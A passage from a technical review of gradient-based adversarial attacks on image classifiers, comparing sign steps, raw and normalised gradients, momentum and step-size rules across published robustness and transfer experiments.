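These results depend on tuning. For sign PGD, they searched seven values of α between 0.2ε and 2ε. For the raw attacks, they searched from 1 to at least 30,000, because input gradients are so small. With the α of 3,000 in their example code, a gradient entry of about 0.00001 can move a pixel to the 8/255 limit in one step. Tuning each attack separately makes the comparison fairer than Agarwal and colleagues' test, which used a shared multiplier. But the comparison doesn't reflect the extra tuning RGD needs. Because raw steps scale with the gradient, someone testing a new defence with RGD has to search for α over several orders of magnitude. RGD may therefore need more runs than PGD,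 although each run takes no more computation.

### Gradient sizes and random sizes

An earlier attempt to restore the relative sizes of the gradient entries used rounding. In *Towards Sharper First-Order Adversary with Quantized Gradients*, Liu and Tsang (2020) divide the gradient by its largest absolute entry, multiply by an integer b, and round each entry to the nearest whole number. Entries below 1 in absolute value before rounding become 1 or −1, according to their sign, because most of them would otherwise round to 0 and leave their pixels unchanged. For g = (3, −1, 0.5, 0.1) and b = 10, the result is (10, −3, 2, 1). With b = 1, the result is the ordinary sign of the gradient.

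With the same α, every pixel moves at least as far as it would under the sign mapping, and some move much further. Liu and Tsang's results on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model show how much this extra movement matters when the attack has few steps.

| Limit and number of steps | Sign PGD | Quantised, b = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255, 10 steps | 47.30% | 46.68% |
| 8/255, 100 steps | 45.31% | 45.57% |
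| 16/255, 10 steps | 28.98% | 24.91% |
| 16/255, 100 steps | 14.02% | 13.87% |

At the larger limit, the quantised attack's lead shrinks from 4 points to 0.15, and at the smaller limit it ends up slightly behind. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, 20 quantised steps lowered accuracy to 88.89%, against 94.26% for 20 sign steps. But if α was 0.01, the value Liu and Tsang give for MNIST, 20 sign steps can move a pixel by at most 0.2, so many pixels can't reach their limit. With b = 1,000, one quantised step moves a pixel the full 0.3 if its gradient entry is above 3% of the largest. Much of the quantised attack's advantage could therefore come from moving pixels further. A sign attack with a larger α would have been the right comparison.

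*WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) provides something close to a control, because its step sizes carry no information about the gradient. The attack multiplies the sign of each gradient entry by a random number between 0 and 2a, drawn anew for every pixel at every step. The average step size is a, as in sign PGD with α = a.

Random sizes helped about as much as the gradient's real sizes. On the CIFAR-10 model released by Mądry's group, 20 steps with random sizes reduced accuracy to 45.92%, compared with 47.04% for sign PGD. With 100 steps the gap fell to 0.09 points, 45.20% against 45.29%. On the group's MNIST model, the random version was ahead by 0.84 points after 100 steps and 0.91 after 500. For comparison, quantised gradients lowered the worst result of 200-step PGD on the group's secret MNIST model by 0.39 points. The settings differ too much to rank the methods, but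 beating sign PGD by half a point isn't evidence that the gradient's sizes are useful, because varying the steps may be enough to produce that gain.

Part of the random attack's lead over PGD also comes from PGD's settings, since Chiang and colleagues found that a better fixed step size improved PGD on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, though, the random attack was stronger at every average step size they tried than PGD was at any fixed step size.

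### Cycles and automatic step sizes

Chiang and colleagues suggest that random steps help because they keep the attack from oscillating between fixed points. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) shows how common such cycles are. If the attack starts at the original image with α = ε/4, a pixel's change can take only nine values, from −ε to ε in steps of ε/4. The current point alone determines each step, so once the attack returns to an earlier point, it repeats the same path forever.

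They ran up to 1,000 steps on 12 robust models and stopped whenever a point recurred. This saved about 90% or more of the steps on eight models, between 40% and 50% on two, and almost none on the last two. The cycles lay on the boundary of the allowed region, and the attack often jumped back and forth between two points, much as sign steps do across the kink in Karimireddy's function. For most of these models, then, hundreds of extra sign steps add nothing. Attacks that succeeded mostly did so early, after a median of two or three steps. This helps explain why attacks with different mappings give such similar results, because the mapping matters only for the few images that are neither easy to attack nor out of reach.

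Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD deals with cycles by shrinking the step. Under an ℓ∞ limit it still uses the sign mapping. It begins with a step of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole allowed range, and blends each new step with a quarter of the previous move. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after 22, 41, 57 and 70 steps, and then at shorter intervals. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size did not change at the last check and the best loss hasn't improved since. After each halving, it returns to the best point found so far.

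Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, which used three fixed step sizes, each with and without momentum. With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 of 43 models. It lowered average robust accuracy by 0.8 points with cross-entropy and 1.9 points with the DLR loss, compared with the fixed version that was most often the best, and it did so without changing the mapping. These gains are larger than RGD's lead over sign PGD in most of Yang and colleagues' tests, although the baselines differ.

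Doldo and colleagues dispute Auto-PGD's advantage over fixed-step PGD. They compared the two attacks on seven CIFAR models. Accuracy under the two attacks differed by at most 1.3 points on three models, and fixed-step PGD left accuracy 7 to 11 points lower on the other four. Both attacks take sign steps on the same loss, so gaps that large could come from a fault in the Auto-PGD runs and need an independent check before anyone relies on them.

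Yang and colleagues tested whether RGD could improve Auto-PGD by replacing the first 2 of its 100 steps. They replaced two steps because that number helped most often, and they tuned α on the result of those two steps. Across 11 models, the RGD start was ahead by 1.4 points on average after two steps. After 100 steps, the average lead was 0.13 points, with a maximum of 0.33 and one tie. The lead nearly disappears because the sign steps that follow find most of the same adversarial examples.

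*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) shortens the steps in a different way. Taking the sign of a gradient entry divides it by its absolute value, as Tao and colleagues also observed. The paper's method instead divides each entry by the square root of the sum of that entry's squares over all steps so far, which is the rule used in AdaGrad, an algorithm for training networks. The first step is the same as a sign step. If an entry then stays the same, its fourth step is half as long as its first.

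### Multi-step attacks under ℓ1 and ℓ2 limits

Under an ℓ1 limit, the best single step changes only the most sensitive pixel. Repeating this step is slow because each pixel needs its own pass through the network. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) used an ℓ1 limit of 10 on MNIST in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. Using the whole limit requires changing at least ten pixels, which takes at least ten passes, plus more to correct any bad choices.

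The sparse attack SLIDE changes many pixels per step. It keeps the gradient entries whose absolute size is above a chosen percentile, replaces them with their signs, sets the rest to zero, and scales the result to a fixed ℓ1 length. On a 32 by 32 colour image, keeping the top 1% changes about 31 values per step. SLIDE also skips pixels that are already fully black or white if the gradient would push them further. It then projects the total change back into the ℓ1 limit.

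SLIDE uses gradient sizes only to choose which pixels to change, then changes them all by the same amount. For g = (3, −1, 0.5, 0.1) and a step of ℓ1 length 0.4, keeping the top half gives (0.2, −0.2, 0, 0), which raises the linearised loss by 0.8. Changing only the first pixel would raise it by 1.2. SLIDE's steps are therefore less efficient, but it needs far fewer of them. Tramèr and Boneh report that SLIDE outperformed the one-pixel method and was competitive with EAD, a slower optimisation attack.

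For ℓ2, the natural multi-step mapping is the gradient divided by its length. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) uses this mapping to search for the smallest change that fools a model. The leading method at the time was Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack. Like the L-BFGS attack of Szegedy's group, it has to search for a constant C that balances the size of the change against misclassification. The best C on MNIST ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ across images.

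Rony and colleagues avoid C by handling direction and length separately. At each step their attack, DDN, does the following:

1. It scales the gradient to length 1, multiplies it by α, and adds it to the running perturbation. This sets the direction.
2. It makes the target length 5% shorter if the current image already fools the model, and 5% longer if it doesn't.
3. It scales the perturbation to the target length and clips the image to valid pixel values.

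Scaling the gradient keeps the steps steady even when cross-entropy grows by several orders of magnitude during the search. In the pseudocode from Rony and colleagues, the running perturbation also keeps its own length from step to step, and only a copy is rescaled to the target length. The accompanying text instead describes stepping from the rescaled image. RGD handles clipping in a similar way to the rescaling in the pseudocode.

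On CIFAR-10, DDN fooled the model on every image with an average ℓ2 change of 0.150 after 100 gradient computations. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed about 36,000 computations to reach an average of 0.154. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's attack averaged 1.40 with 54,000 computations, slightly better than DDN's 1.46 with 100. Neither attack takes signs, so this comparison is evidence for controlling length separately from direction, but it doesn't show how a sign step of equal ℓ2 length would have done.

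### Mappings in recent robustness evaluations

Recent work mostly uses the mapping that matches the norm. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025), a study of networks as models of the brain, uses sign steps under an ℓ∞ limit and normalised gradients under an ℓ2 limit. *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off* (2026) uses sign PGD, I-FGSM, Auto-PGD and AutoAttack, the ensemble that Croce and Hein built around Auto-PGD. In a survey, Guo and colleagues repeat the claim that RGD consistently outperforms PGD, but they are summarising Yang and colleagues' results and add no new evidence.

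*SDM* (2026) presents an attack for evaluating robustness. The ℓ2 version in its appendix normalises the gradient and then applies the sign function to the result. Normalising doesn't change any signs, so the update as printed is an ordinary sign step.

The step size can also make a multi-step attack look worse than it is. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) examines why 10-step sign PGD had been weaker than FGSM against cybersecurity classifiers for tabular data. The step size α was 0.01, while the perturbation limit went up to at least 0.30. Ten steps cover at most 0.1, so at a limit of 0.30 PGD could make only a third of the change that FGSM made in one step. With α of 0.05 or more, PGD overtook FGSM.

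The mapping can determine whether a defence seems to work. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compares CIFAR-10 classifiers trained by reinforcement learning with conventionally trained ones. Under 100 steps of ℓ2 PGD, which uses the full gradient, the reinforcement-learning models were much more robust. Under ℓ∞ PGD, which uses signs, their advantage never exceeded 4 points unless they also had adversarial training. The paper suggests that reinforcement learning disrupts the gradient in ways that the sign function removes. This is plausible, but the tests also differed in the norm and the size of the allowed change. Running the ℓ2 attack with sign steps scaled to the same ℓ2 length would show how much of the difference is due to the mapping.

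## Transfer experiments that replace the sign function

On a known model, dropping the sign function usually changes robust accuracy by less than one or two percentage points. The reported effects on transfer attacks are much larger, often 10 points or more. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the gradient on a surrogate model and can't check it against the victim's gradient.

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared the two mappings on five ImageNet networks: ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They took 100 images that all five networks classified correctly, changed them with a single step computed on one network (the surrogate), and measured the accuracy of the other four (the victims). Lower accuracy means better transfer. The victim columns below are averages of their results for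 each surrogate.

| Surrogate | Victims, gradient step | Victims, sign step | Surrogate itself, gradient step | Surrogate itself, sign step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 14.5% | 22.3% | 4% | 12% |
| ResNet-101 | 16.5% | 25.8% | 4% | 13% |
| ResNet-50 | 20.8% | 27.5% | 5% | 10% |
| VGG-16 | 14.5% | 19.0% | 1% | 0% |
| GoogLeNet | 21.5% | 38.0% | 1% | 2% |

The gradient step transferred better in 19 of the 20 surrogate–victim pairs and tied in the other. Over all pairs, the victims' accuracy averaged 17.6% after a gradient step and 26.5% after a sign step.

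Liu and colleagues chose each multiplier so that the root-mean-square change per pixel value was about 23 on the 0-to-255 scale. That figure is the ℓ2 length divided by the square root of the number of values, so they equalised the ℓ2 length of the changes but did not limit the ℓ∞ norm. The sign step moves nearly every value by about 23, while the gradient step can move some values further than an ℓ∞ limit of 23 would allow. If the gradient's entries followed a normal distribution, the gradient step would move one value in 20 by more than 45, and a few hundred of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 image by more than 69.

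On a single model, the linearised loss predicts that a step along the gradient will work better than a step of equal ℓ2 length along its sign, and it did on four of the five surrogates. The transfer result may therefore come mostly from this single-model advantage. Liu and colleagues suggest this explanation for a related test, in which they searched along each direction for the smallest step that fooled both VGG-16 and ResNet-152. Fooling both models on every image took root-mean-square changes of up to 81 with the gradient and up to 87 with the sign.

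The gap almost disappeared when they computed the step on four networks together and tested it on the fifth. At a root-mean-square change of about 17, the held-out network's accuracy averaged 20.6% with the gradient and 22.4% with the sign. With only 100 images, a difference of 1.8 points could easily be due to chance.

### How much a surrogate's gradient says about the victim's

Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different networks are almost perpendicular. The average cosine of the angle between them ranged from 0.01 to 0.04, depending on the pair of networks.

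A small cosine still matters in so many dimensions. Two random directions in 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.0026, so 0.03 is roughly 12 times what chance would give. If the entries of both gradients followed a normal distribution, the share of pixels whose signs agree would be ½ + arcsin(0.03)/π, or 51%. Out of 150,528 values, a sign step on the surrogate would then move about 2,900 more in the right direction for the victim than in the wrong one, whereas random signs typically give a surplus or deficit of about 390. (These are direct calculations from the cosines.)

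This weak agreement is still enough for a transferred step to reduce accuracy far more than random noise of the same length. Noise with a root-mean-square change of 23.6 left the five networks with accuracies between 67% and 86%.

Weak agreement between the surrogate's and victim's gradients is not in itself a reason to prefer one mapping over another. Suppose the victim's gradient is, on average, half the surrogate's, and the remaining differences are unrelated to the surrogate's gradient. A step from any mapping then gains, on average, half as much on the victim as on the surrogate. For the earlier gradient g = (3, −1, 0.5, 0.1) and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, the average gain on the victim would be 0.23 for the sign step and 0.19 for a gradient step scaled to the same length and then clipped. The step that most increases the surrogate's linearised loss would also have the largest average gain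 on the victim.

The best mapping can also differ because of curvature, apart from the earlier case where the surrogate's small gradient entries tend to have the wrong sign for the victim. A multi-step attack changes direction many times as it follows the surrogate's loss surface, and some of those changes may come from curvature that only the surrogate has.

Liu and colleagues used the training algorithm Adam to attack a surrogate network. When the attack changed images by a root-mean-square amount of only 1.2 to 1.6, the surrogate misclassified every image, but the other networks still classified 84% to 100% of them correctly. With larger steps and changes of about 23, the other networks' accuracy fell to between 5% and 39%. Success on the surrogate is therefore a poor guide to transfer, and a replacement for the sign function may transfer better only because it changes the images more.

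Yuan and colleagues trained a small network to choose a multiplier for the raw gradient at each step. When they used only one classifier in training, the multipliers grew as large as possible, and the attack succeeded more often on that classifier but transferred much less well. With clipping, multipliers that large produce sign steps, so training on one classifier pushed the attack towards very long sign steps. To prevent this, they computed the gradient on one classifier and adjusted the multipliers using the loss of another. The result doesn't show how much of the drop in transfer came from taking the sign and how much came from the step length.

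### Four replacements for the sign

Besides their step of equal ℓ2 length, Cheng and colleagues proposed a rank-scaled version, which multiplies the gradient by 1/|gₖ|, where |gₖ| is the K-th smallest absolute entry. The pixel with that entry moves by exactly α, while pixels with larger absolute entries move further and those with smaller ones move less.

*Staircase Sign Method for Boosting Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) keeps the signs but weights each one by the rank of its gradient entry's absolute value. The method sorts the entries by absolute value into K equal-sized groups and multiplies the signs by 1/K in the lowest group, 3/K in the next, and so on up to (2K − 1)/K. Yuan's scaling factor, γ, is a fixed number chosen in advance.

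The table applies each replacement to g = (3, −1, 0.5, 0.1), before clipping.

| Mapping | Step, in units of α | ℓ2 length relative to the sign step | Cosine with g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | (1, −1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.72 |
| Equal length | (1.87, −0.62, 0.31, 0.06) | 1 | 1 |
| Rank-scaled, K = 2 | (6, −2, 1, 0.2) | 3.2 | 1 |
| Staircase, K = 4 | (1.75, −1.25, 0.75, 0.25) | 1.15 | 0.94 |
| Fixed scale | (3, −1, 0.5, 0.1) times γ/α | depends on γ | 1 |

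Only the fixed-scale step depends on the scale of the loss. The equal-length and rank-scaled steps point in the same direction and differ only in size, so any difference between their results must come from step size and the resulting clipping.

### Equal length and rank scaling

Cheng and colleagues ran ten-step attacks with ε = 16 and α = 1.6 on 1,000 images from an ImageNet-compatible set. They used four surrogates (Inception v3, Inception v4, ResNet-152 and Inception-ResNet v2) and tested each attack on the other three networks and on DenseNet-161. They also repeated the attacks with momentum, which adds earlier gradients to the current one. The success rates below are averages over the 16 surrogate–victim pairs, and the lengths are averages over the four surrogates.

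| Mapping | Success without momentum | ℓ2 length without momentum | Success with momentum | ℓ2 length with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 27.7% | 20.8 | 56.6% | 46.9 |
| Equal length | 37.5% | 18.7 | 55.4% | 35.7 |
| Rank-scaled | 46.5% | 36.3 | 60.0% | 50.2 |

The paper describes the lengths as averages over the iterations, but they fit only the total change after the last iteration, with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1. On that scale, a single sign step has an ℓ2 length of 6.5, and changing all 268,203 values by the maximum allowed gives a length of 65. On a scale from 0 to 1, the maximum length would be 32.5, which is less than several of the reported lengths.

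The perturbation lengths seem to explain much of the result. Without momentum, the sign attack ends with 32% of the maximum length, about the same as ten steps with random signs. Its steps largely cancel, so most pixels never come near the ℓ∞ limit, and the step size constrains the attack more than ε does. Steps of equal ℓ2 length along the gradient should do better here, and the equal-length method gained 9.8 points with a slightly smaller total change. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, clipping affected at most 0.8% of the equal-length method's pixel values.

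With momentum, successive steps reinforce one another, and the sign attack's total change reaches 72% of the maximum length. Clipping now affects 15% of the equal-length method's pixel values by the tenth step, and the method goes from outperforming the sign attack to trailing it by 1.2 points. Its total change is 24% shorter than the sign attack's, so it is still more effective per unit of ℓ2 length, but the sign attack uses more of the change that a fixed ε allows.

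The rank-scaled attack has the highest success rate in both cases, but without momentum its total change is 74% longer than the sign attack's. In these tests K was 120,000, so about 55% of the 268,203 values had larger gradient entries and moved further than α before clipping. (The table of lengths gives K as 12,000, probably a misprint.) Cheng and colleagues didn't test sign steps with a larger α. Such a test could show how much of the 18.8-point gain comes from distance alone.

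The choice of K also favoured the new method. The researchers tried values across the whole range, using Inception v3 as the surrogate, and chose K by the attack's average success against the same victim models that appear in the results. They left the sign attack's α at 1.6. The equal-length method has no such setting to tune, so its 9.8-point gain is the more trustworthy of the two gains.

The gains held up better against three networks trained partly on adversarial examples from other models. The sign attack's average success was 10.5%, compared with 19.0% for equal length and 19.5% for rank scaling with K raised to 200,000. With momentum, the sign attack reached 21.8%, equal length 25.2% and rank scaling 24.1%. Equal length kept its lead over the sign attack even though clipping shortened its changes.

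That lead disappeared once the attacks also transformed the input. The strongest combination used momentum, random resizing, and shifted and rescaled copies of the image. Against the adversarially trained victims, it succeeded on 68.6% of images with the sign, 68.5% with equal length and 69.6% with rank scaling. Against the ordinary victims, the figures were 73.4%, 72.8% and 77.7%. Only rank scaling, which takes longer steps, kept a notable advantage.

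Targeted attacks have more room for improvement. In a test that used random resizing and computed the gradient on three networks together, success on the held-out network averaged 10.5% with the sign, 19.0% with equal length and 29.6% with rank scaling. The first 8.5 points of improvement again came without a longer step, and the further 10.6 points came from taking a longer step in the same direction.

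Cheng and colleagues judged visibility from sample images. They considered the equal-length examples nearly the same as the sign examples and conceded that rank scaling slightly raises the noise level.

### The staircase sign

All five people who wrote the staircase paper also worked on the Cheng paper, and the experiments in both papers used the same images, attack strength and targeted step size. Zhang and colleagues set K, the number of groups, to 64, so the weights run from 1/64 to 127/64 and average 1. Pixels in the top group move almost twice as far as they would under the sign mapping, and those in the bottom group hardly move.

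They say the staircase keeps the magnitude of the perturbation, which is true of the average absolute change but not of the ℓ2 length. Uneven weights with an average of 1 make the step longer in ℓ2, by 15% for 64 groups, so the comparison equalises only ε and the average size of a step before clipping.

They also argue that pixels can still reach the ℓ∞ limit if each pixel's weight varies randomly from step to step. On an exactly linear loss, the ranks never change, so a pixel in the bottom group would end only 1/64 of the way to its limit, a change of 0.25 when ε = 16. The staircase would then raise the loss less than the sign function would.

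At the first step of a real attack on three networks, the cosine between the step and the surrogate's gradient averaged 0.84 with the staircase and 0.64 with the sign. Zhang and colleagues don't aim for a cosine of 1, because they expect a step that fits the surrogate too closely to fit the victim less well. On held-out victims, the staircase raised the cosine between the step and the victim's gradient by an average of 37.8%. Closer alignment with the surrogate could be a simpler explanation for most of that gain, since the cosine with the surrogate's gradient rose by 31%.

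The non-targeted attacks used four surrogate models, each tested against eight victim models. Replacing the sign function with the staircase function raised the average success rate from 24.1% to 33.2%, but only from 45.0% to 46.8% when the attacks used momentum. This matches the pattern in Cheng's results, although it isn't independent confirmation because the two studies share authorship and test images.

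Longer steps don't always remove the staircase's advantage over the sign function. The patch-wise method, one of the attacks tested, multiplies the usual step size by an amplification factor of 5, and the staircase still raised its average success rate from 44.7% to 51.5%. If sign attacks lagged only because their steps were too short, amplification should have closed more of that gap.

Some of the targeted gains come from a stronger attack on the surrogates. Zhang and colleagues attacked eight networks together, including adversarially trained ones, and tested the resulting images on a ninth. These are the averages for two of their attacks.

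| Attack | Surrogate success, sign | Surrogate success, staircase | Victim success, sign | Victim success, staircase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted copies and random resizing | 56.1% | 77.5% | 12.1% | 29.6% |
| Improved patch-wise attack with both transformations | 94.1% | 94.3% | 52.7% | 56.7% |

In the first row, the sign attack often failed to reach the target class even on the surrogate networks, whose gradients it used. This failure to optimise explains part of its poor transfer, but not all of it, because replacing the sign function also raised victim success from 22% to 38% of surrogate success. The second row gives a cleaner estimate of the effect on transfer, because surrogate success hardly changed. In that row, the staircase raised victim success by 4 points.

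The attack seems to depend more on a rough ranking of the pixels by gradient magnitude than on the exact proportions between those magnitudes. With only two groups, the staircase gives entries a weight of 0.5 if their magnitude is below the median and 1.5 if it is above. This markedly improved results on the surrogates, and the benefit levelled off at about 64 groups.

### The scaled gradient

Yuan and colleagues tuned their fixed multiplier γ on separate validation images, 10,000 from the CIFAR-10 training set and 1,000 from ImageNet. This avoids one weakness of Cheng's rank-scaled tests. But they don't list a similarly tuned α for the sign attacks, so those attacks may still have been at a disadvantage.

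They also reported that their sign attack with momentum ended with a root-mean-square change of 5.84 at ε = 8 on CIFAR-10, or 73% of the limit. This is close to the 72% inferred from Cheng's momentum results.

| Test | Average transfer success, sign | Average transfer success, scaled gradient | Root-mean-square change, sign | Root-mean-square change, scaled gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted, momentum | 85.8% | 89.6% | 5.84 | 5.75 |
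| CIFAR-10, targeted, momentum | 42.1% | 49.8% | 5.73 | 5.59 |
| ImageNet, untargeted, shifted copies | 79.4% | 81.8% | 11.11 | 9.69 |

The CIFAR-10 rows are averages over seven victim models, attacked with examples made on RegNet. The ImageNet row is an average over eight victim models, attacked with examples made on Inception-ResNet v2. On twelve defended ImageNet models, replacing the sign with the scaled gradient raised the success rate of the same attack with shifted copies from 57.7% to 60.7%. Across the untargeted tests, the scaled gradient's root-mean-square change was 1% to 14% smaller than the sign's.

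A larger total change therefore can't explain these gains. They are also more convincing than Cheng's first comparison because the CIFAR-10 attacks already use momentum, and with momentum the equal-length method had lost its advantage on ordinary networks. A tuned γ can make better use of the allowed range than a step tied to the length of the sign vector. However, the experiments again lack a control in which the sign attack's α is chosen on the same validation images.

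The experiments are hard to reproduce exactly from the published formula, which divides each new gradient by its ℓ1 length, the sum of its absolute entries, before adding it to the momentum. On an image with 268,203 values, an ImageNet γ of 0.4 would change each value by an average of only 0.0000015 at the first step. The gradient was probably divided by its average absolute entry instead, or γ was in different units.

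Yuan and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for better transfer. It uses the interaction between two pixels, a measure from game theory of how much more they contribute to the attack together than separately. Earlier work had found that perturbations with less interaction tend to transfer better. For a momentum attack, ignoring clipping and gradient normalisation, they derive an average interaction of

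Aγ² + 2Bγ³

where A and B depend on the gradient and curvature of the loss, and B is at least zero. They treat the sign attack as a raw-gradient attack with a very large γ and conclude that it has more interaction.

The argument doesn't isolate the effect of the mapping. The sign function multiplies each entry by a different number, 1/|gᵢ|, so no single γ reproduces it. The formula also goes to zero as γ does, but a γ of zero leaves the image unchanged, so the attack fails. The formula describes the effect of making a perturbation larger, and Liu's results with Adam show that a very small perturbation can transfer badly. Yuan's group measured less interaction in their own perturbations than in those of the sign attack with momentum, but this doesn't show that less interaction caused the better transfer.

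### The raw gradient with and without a running total

Yang and colleagues built RGD, an attack that keeps an unclipped running total. Their transfer tests give a less favourable picture of the raw gradient. They attacked ImageNet images on ResNet-50 with ε = 8/255 and tested the resulting images on DenseNet-121. Sign PGD succeeded on 54.52% of images, raw PGD on 24.34% and RGD on 59.42%.

Raw PGD and RGD both use raw gradients, so dropping the sign function can't explain the 35-point gap between them. RGD's 4.9-point lead over the sign function here combines the effects of gradient sizes and the running total, as its lead did in the tests on a known model.

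Normalisation most likely explains why raw PGD did poorly and Cheng's and Yuan's methods did not. All three add a multiple of the gradient and clip after every step, but Cheng's equal-length method rescales the gradient for every image at every step, and Yuan's momentum attack divides each new gradient by its size. Raw PGD uses the same α for all images, even though their gradients differ greatly in size. Running raw PGD with normalised gradients on the same pair of networks would test this explanation directly.

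Yang and colleagues found that the raw gradient transferred better than the sign against robust victims. Similarly, Cheng's equal-length attack kept its advantage longest against adversarially trained networks. The surrogates in both studies may be less informative about such victims. If so, moving every pixel by the same amount puts too much of the change into pixels where the surrogate's gradient is unreliable. Neither comparison tests this explanation. A direct test would group the pixels by the size of the surrogate's gradient and count how often the victim's gradient has the same sign in each group.

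## Transfer experiments on step size and number of steps

Most of the sign attacks in these transfer comparisons set the step size by the same rule, α = ε/T, where T is the number of steps. For example, α is 1.6 when ε = 16 and T = 10. Other mappings beat the sign under this rule, but part of their advantage may come from the step size.

### How the ε/T rule limits a pixel

Under this rule, a pixel reaches its limit only if all T signs agree. If k of the T signs disagree with the rest, the pixel's total change is ε(1 − 2k/T). In a ten-step attack with ε = 16, one contrary sign reduces the total change to 12.8, and two reduce it to 9.6. If the signs alternate, the pixel goes up by 1.6 and back down five times, ending at its original value.

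If the signs were random, the root-mean-square change would be ε/√T. That is 32% of ε for ten steps, as in Cheng's sign attack without momentum, and 22% for twenty. Adding steps under this rule therefore tends to shrink the total change, even with ε fixed.

Not all software sets the step size to ε/T. The momentum attack in Torchattacks defaults to ten steps of 2/255 with a limit of 8/255, so each step is 2.5 times ε/T. A pixel that moves in the opposite direction in three of the ten steps can still reach the limit if those three come early. With a step size of ε/T, it would end only 3.2/255 from its original value.

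### Why more steps can transfer worse

Tao and colleagues ran I-FGSM on ResNet-50 with ε = 16/255 and tested the images on Inception v3. The success rate was 37.1% with two steps and 15.5% with twenty. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had already reported that I-FGSM transfers less well as the number of steps grows, and proposed changing the step size on a schedule.

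*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) benchmarked one-step FGSM with the same surrogate, victim and ε. The table combines its FGSM result with Tao's I-FGSM results and adds the change that random signs would produce.

| Steps | Step size | Root-mean-square change with random signs | Transfer success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 32.8% |
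| 2 | 8 | 11.3 | 37.1% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 5.1 | 18.5% |
| 20 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 15.5% |

The two-step result must come from a separate attack with long steps. Two steps of a twenty-step attack would move each pixel by at most 1.6, and a change that small is very unlikely to fool another network on 37% of images. The step size therefore changes along with the number of steps, and the fall in transfer could come from the smaller total change or from following the surrogate's gradient too closely. Adding steps while keeping α fixed would separate these explanations.

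Wang's benchmark suggests that distance matters a great deal. I-FGSM, which takes ten short sign steps, fooled the surrogate on 99.6% of images, while FGSM, which takes one full-length sign step, fooled it on only 49.2%. Yet FGSM transferred better to all 12 victims, with an average success rate of 28.7% against 21.7% for I-FGSM. The staircase sign, a supposedly better mapping, averaged 25.7% with the same ten short steps, which is still below FGSM.

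The patch-wise attack takes longer steps. Its version in Torchattacks multiplies the step size by 10 by default, so each of its ten steps has size ε. In Wang's benchmark, its success rate averaged 40.2% on the victim models, nearly twice I-FGSM's. However, it also redistributes any change beyond a pixel's limit to neighbouring pixels, so its advantage doesn't come from step length alone.

Tao and colleagues attribute the loss of transfer both to steps that never shrink and to overfitting. If the steps never shrink, the attack can keep overshooting a peak in the surrogate's loss and fail to raise the loss as far as it could. An overfitted attack raises the loss in ways that other networks don't share. I-FGSM fooled their surrogate on 99.7% of images, so poor convergence on the surrogate is unlikely to be the main reason transfer fell.

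### How momentum uses gradient size

Momentum keeps a pixel moving in one direction when its gradient briefly changes sign. Yinpeng Dong and others introduced the standard version, MI-FGSM, which won the targeted and untargeted attack competitions at the 2017 NIPS conference. It updates a running sum m before taking the sign:

m(t+1) = μm(t) + g(t)/‖g(t)‖₁

x(t+1) = clip( x(t) + α·sign(m(t+1)) )

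With the usual μ = 1, earlier gradients keep their full weight in m. Dividing each gradient by its ℓ1 norm gives every step the same total weight. Without this normalization, the first gradient could contribute almost nothing if the model starts out confident. Larger entries within each gradient still contribute more to m, so their relative sizes affect the sign of m, even though the attack then discards its size.

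The following example shows one pixel in a four-step attack with ε = 16 and α = 4. Its gradient entry at each step is in units of the average absolute entry at that step.

| Step | Gradient entry | Running sum | Total change, I-FGSM | Total change, MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | −1 | 4 | 0 | 16 |

I-FGSM gives large and small gradient entries the same weight, so the pixel returns to its original value. MI-FGSM moves the pixel to its limit because the positive entries outweigh the negative ones.

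In Tao's tests with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, momentum raised the average attack success rate on six victim models from 20.4% to 35.2%. Momentum probably helps partly by giving better directions and partly by making the total change larger, as it did in Cheng's experiments.

### An attack with decaying steps

Tao and colleagues replace the sign in MI-FGSM with a separate factor d for each pixel i:

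d(t,i) = min( d(t−1,i), 1/|m(t+1,i)| ), starting from d(0,i) = 1

x(t+1,i) = clip( x(t,i) + α·d(t,i)·m(t+1,i) )

If d were always 1/|m|, d·m would be the sign of m. The minimum prevents d from rising when the momentum shrinks. If a pixel's |m| peaks at 5 and later falls to 1, d stays at 0.2 and the pixel moves by 0.2α, whereas MI-FGSM would still move it by α.

But because the starting value is 1, d doesn't fall until |m| exceeds 1. Below that, the pixel moves by α·m, which is momentum ascent without a sign function. Its steps grow as the momentum builds up rather than decaying.

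If the attack divides each gradient by its ℓ1 norm, as in the formula, this applies to practically every pixel, and the steps are far too small, as they are with Yuan's published formula. Tao and colleagues set α to γε/T, with γ between 2 and 4. At γ = 3, ten steps would change pixel values by at most 0.002 on average on the 0-to-255 scale.

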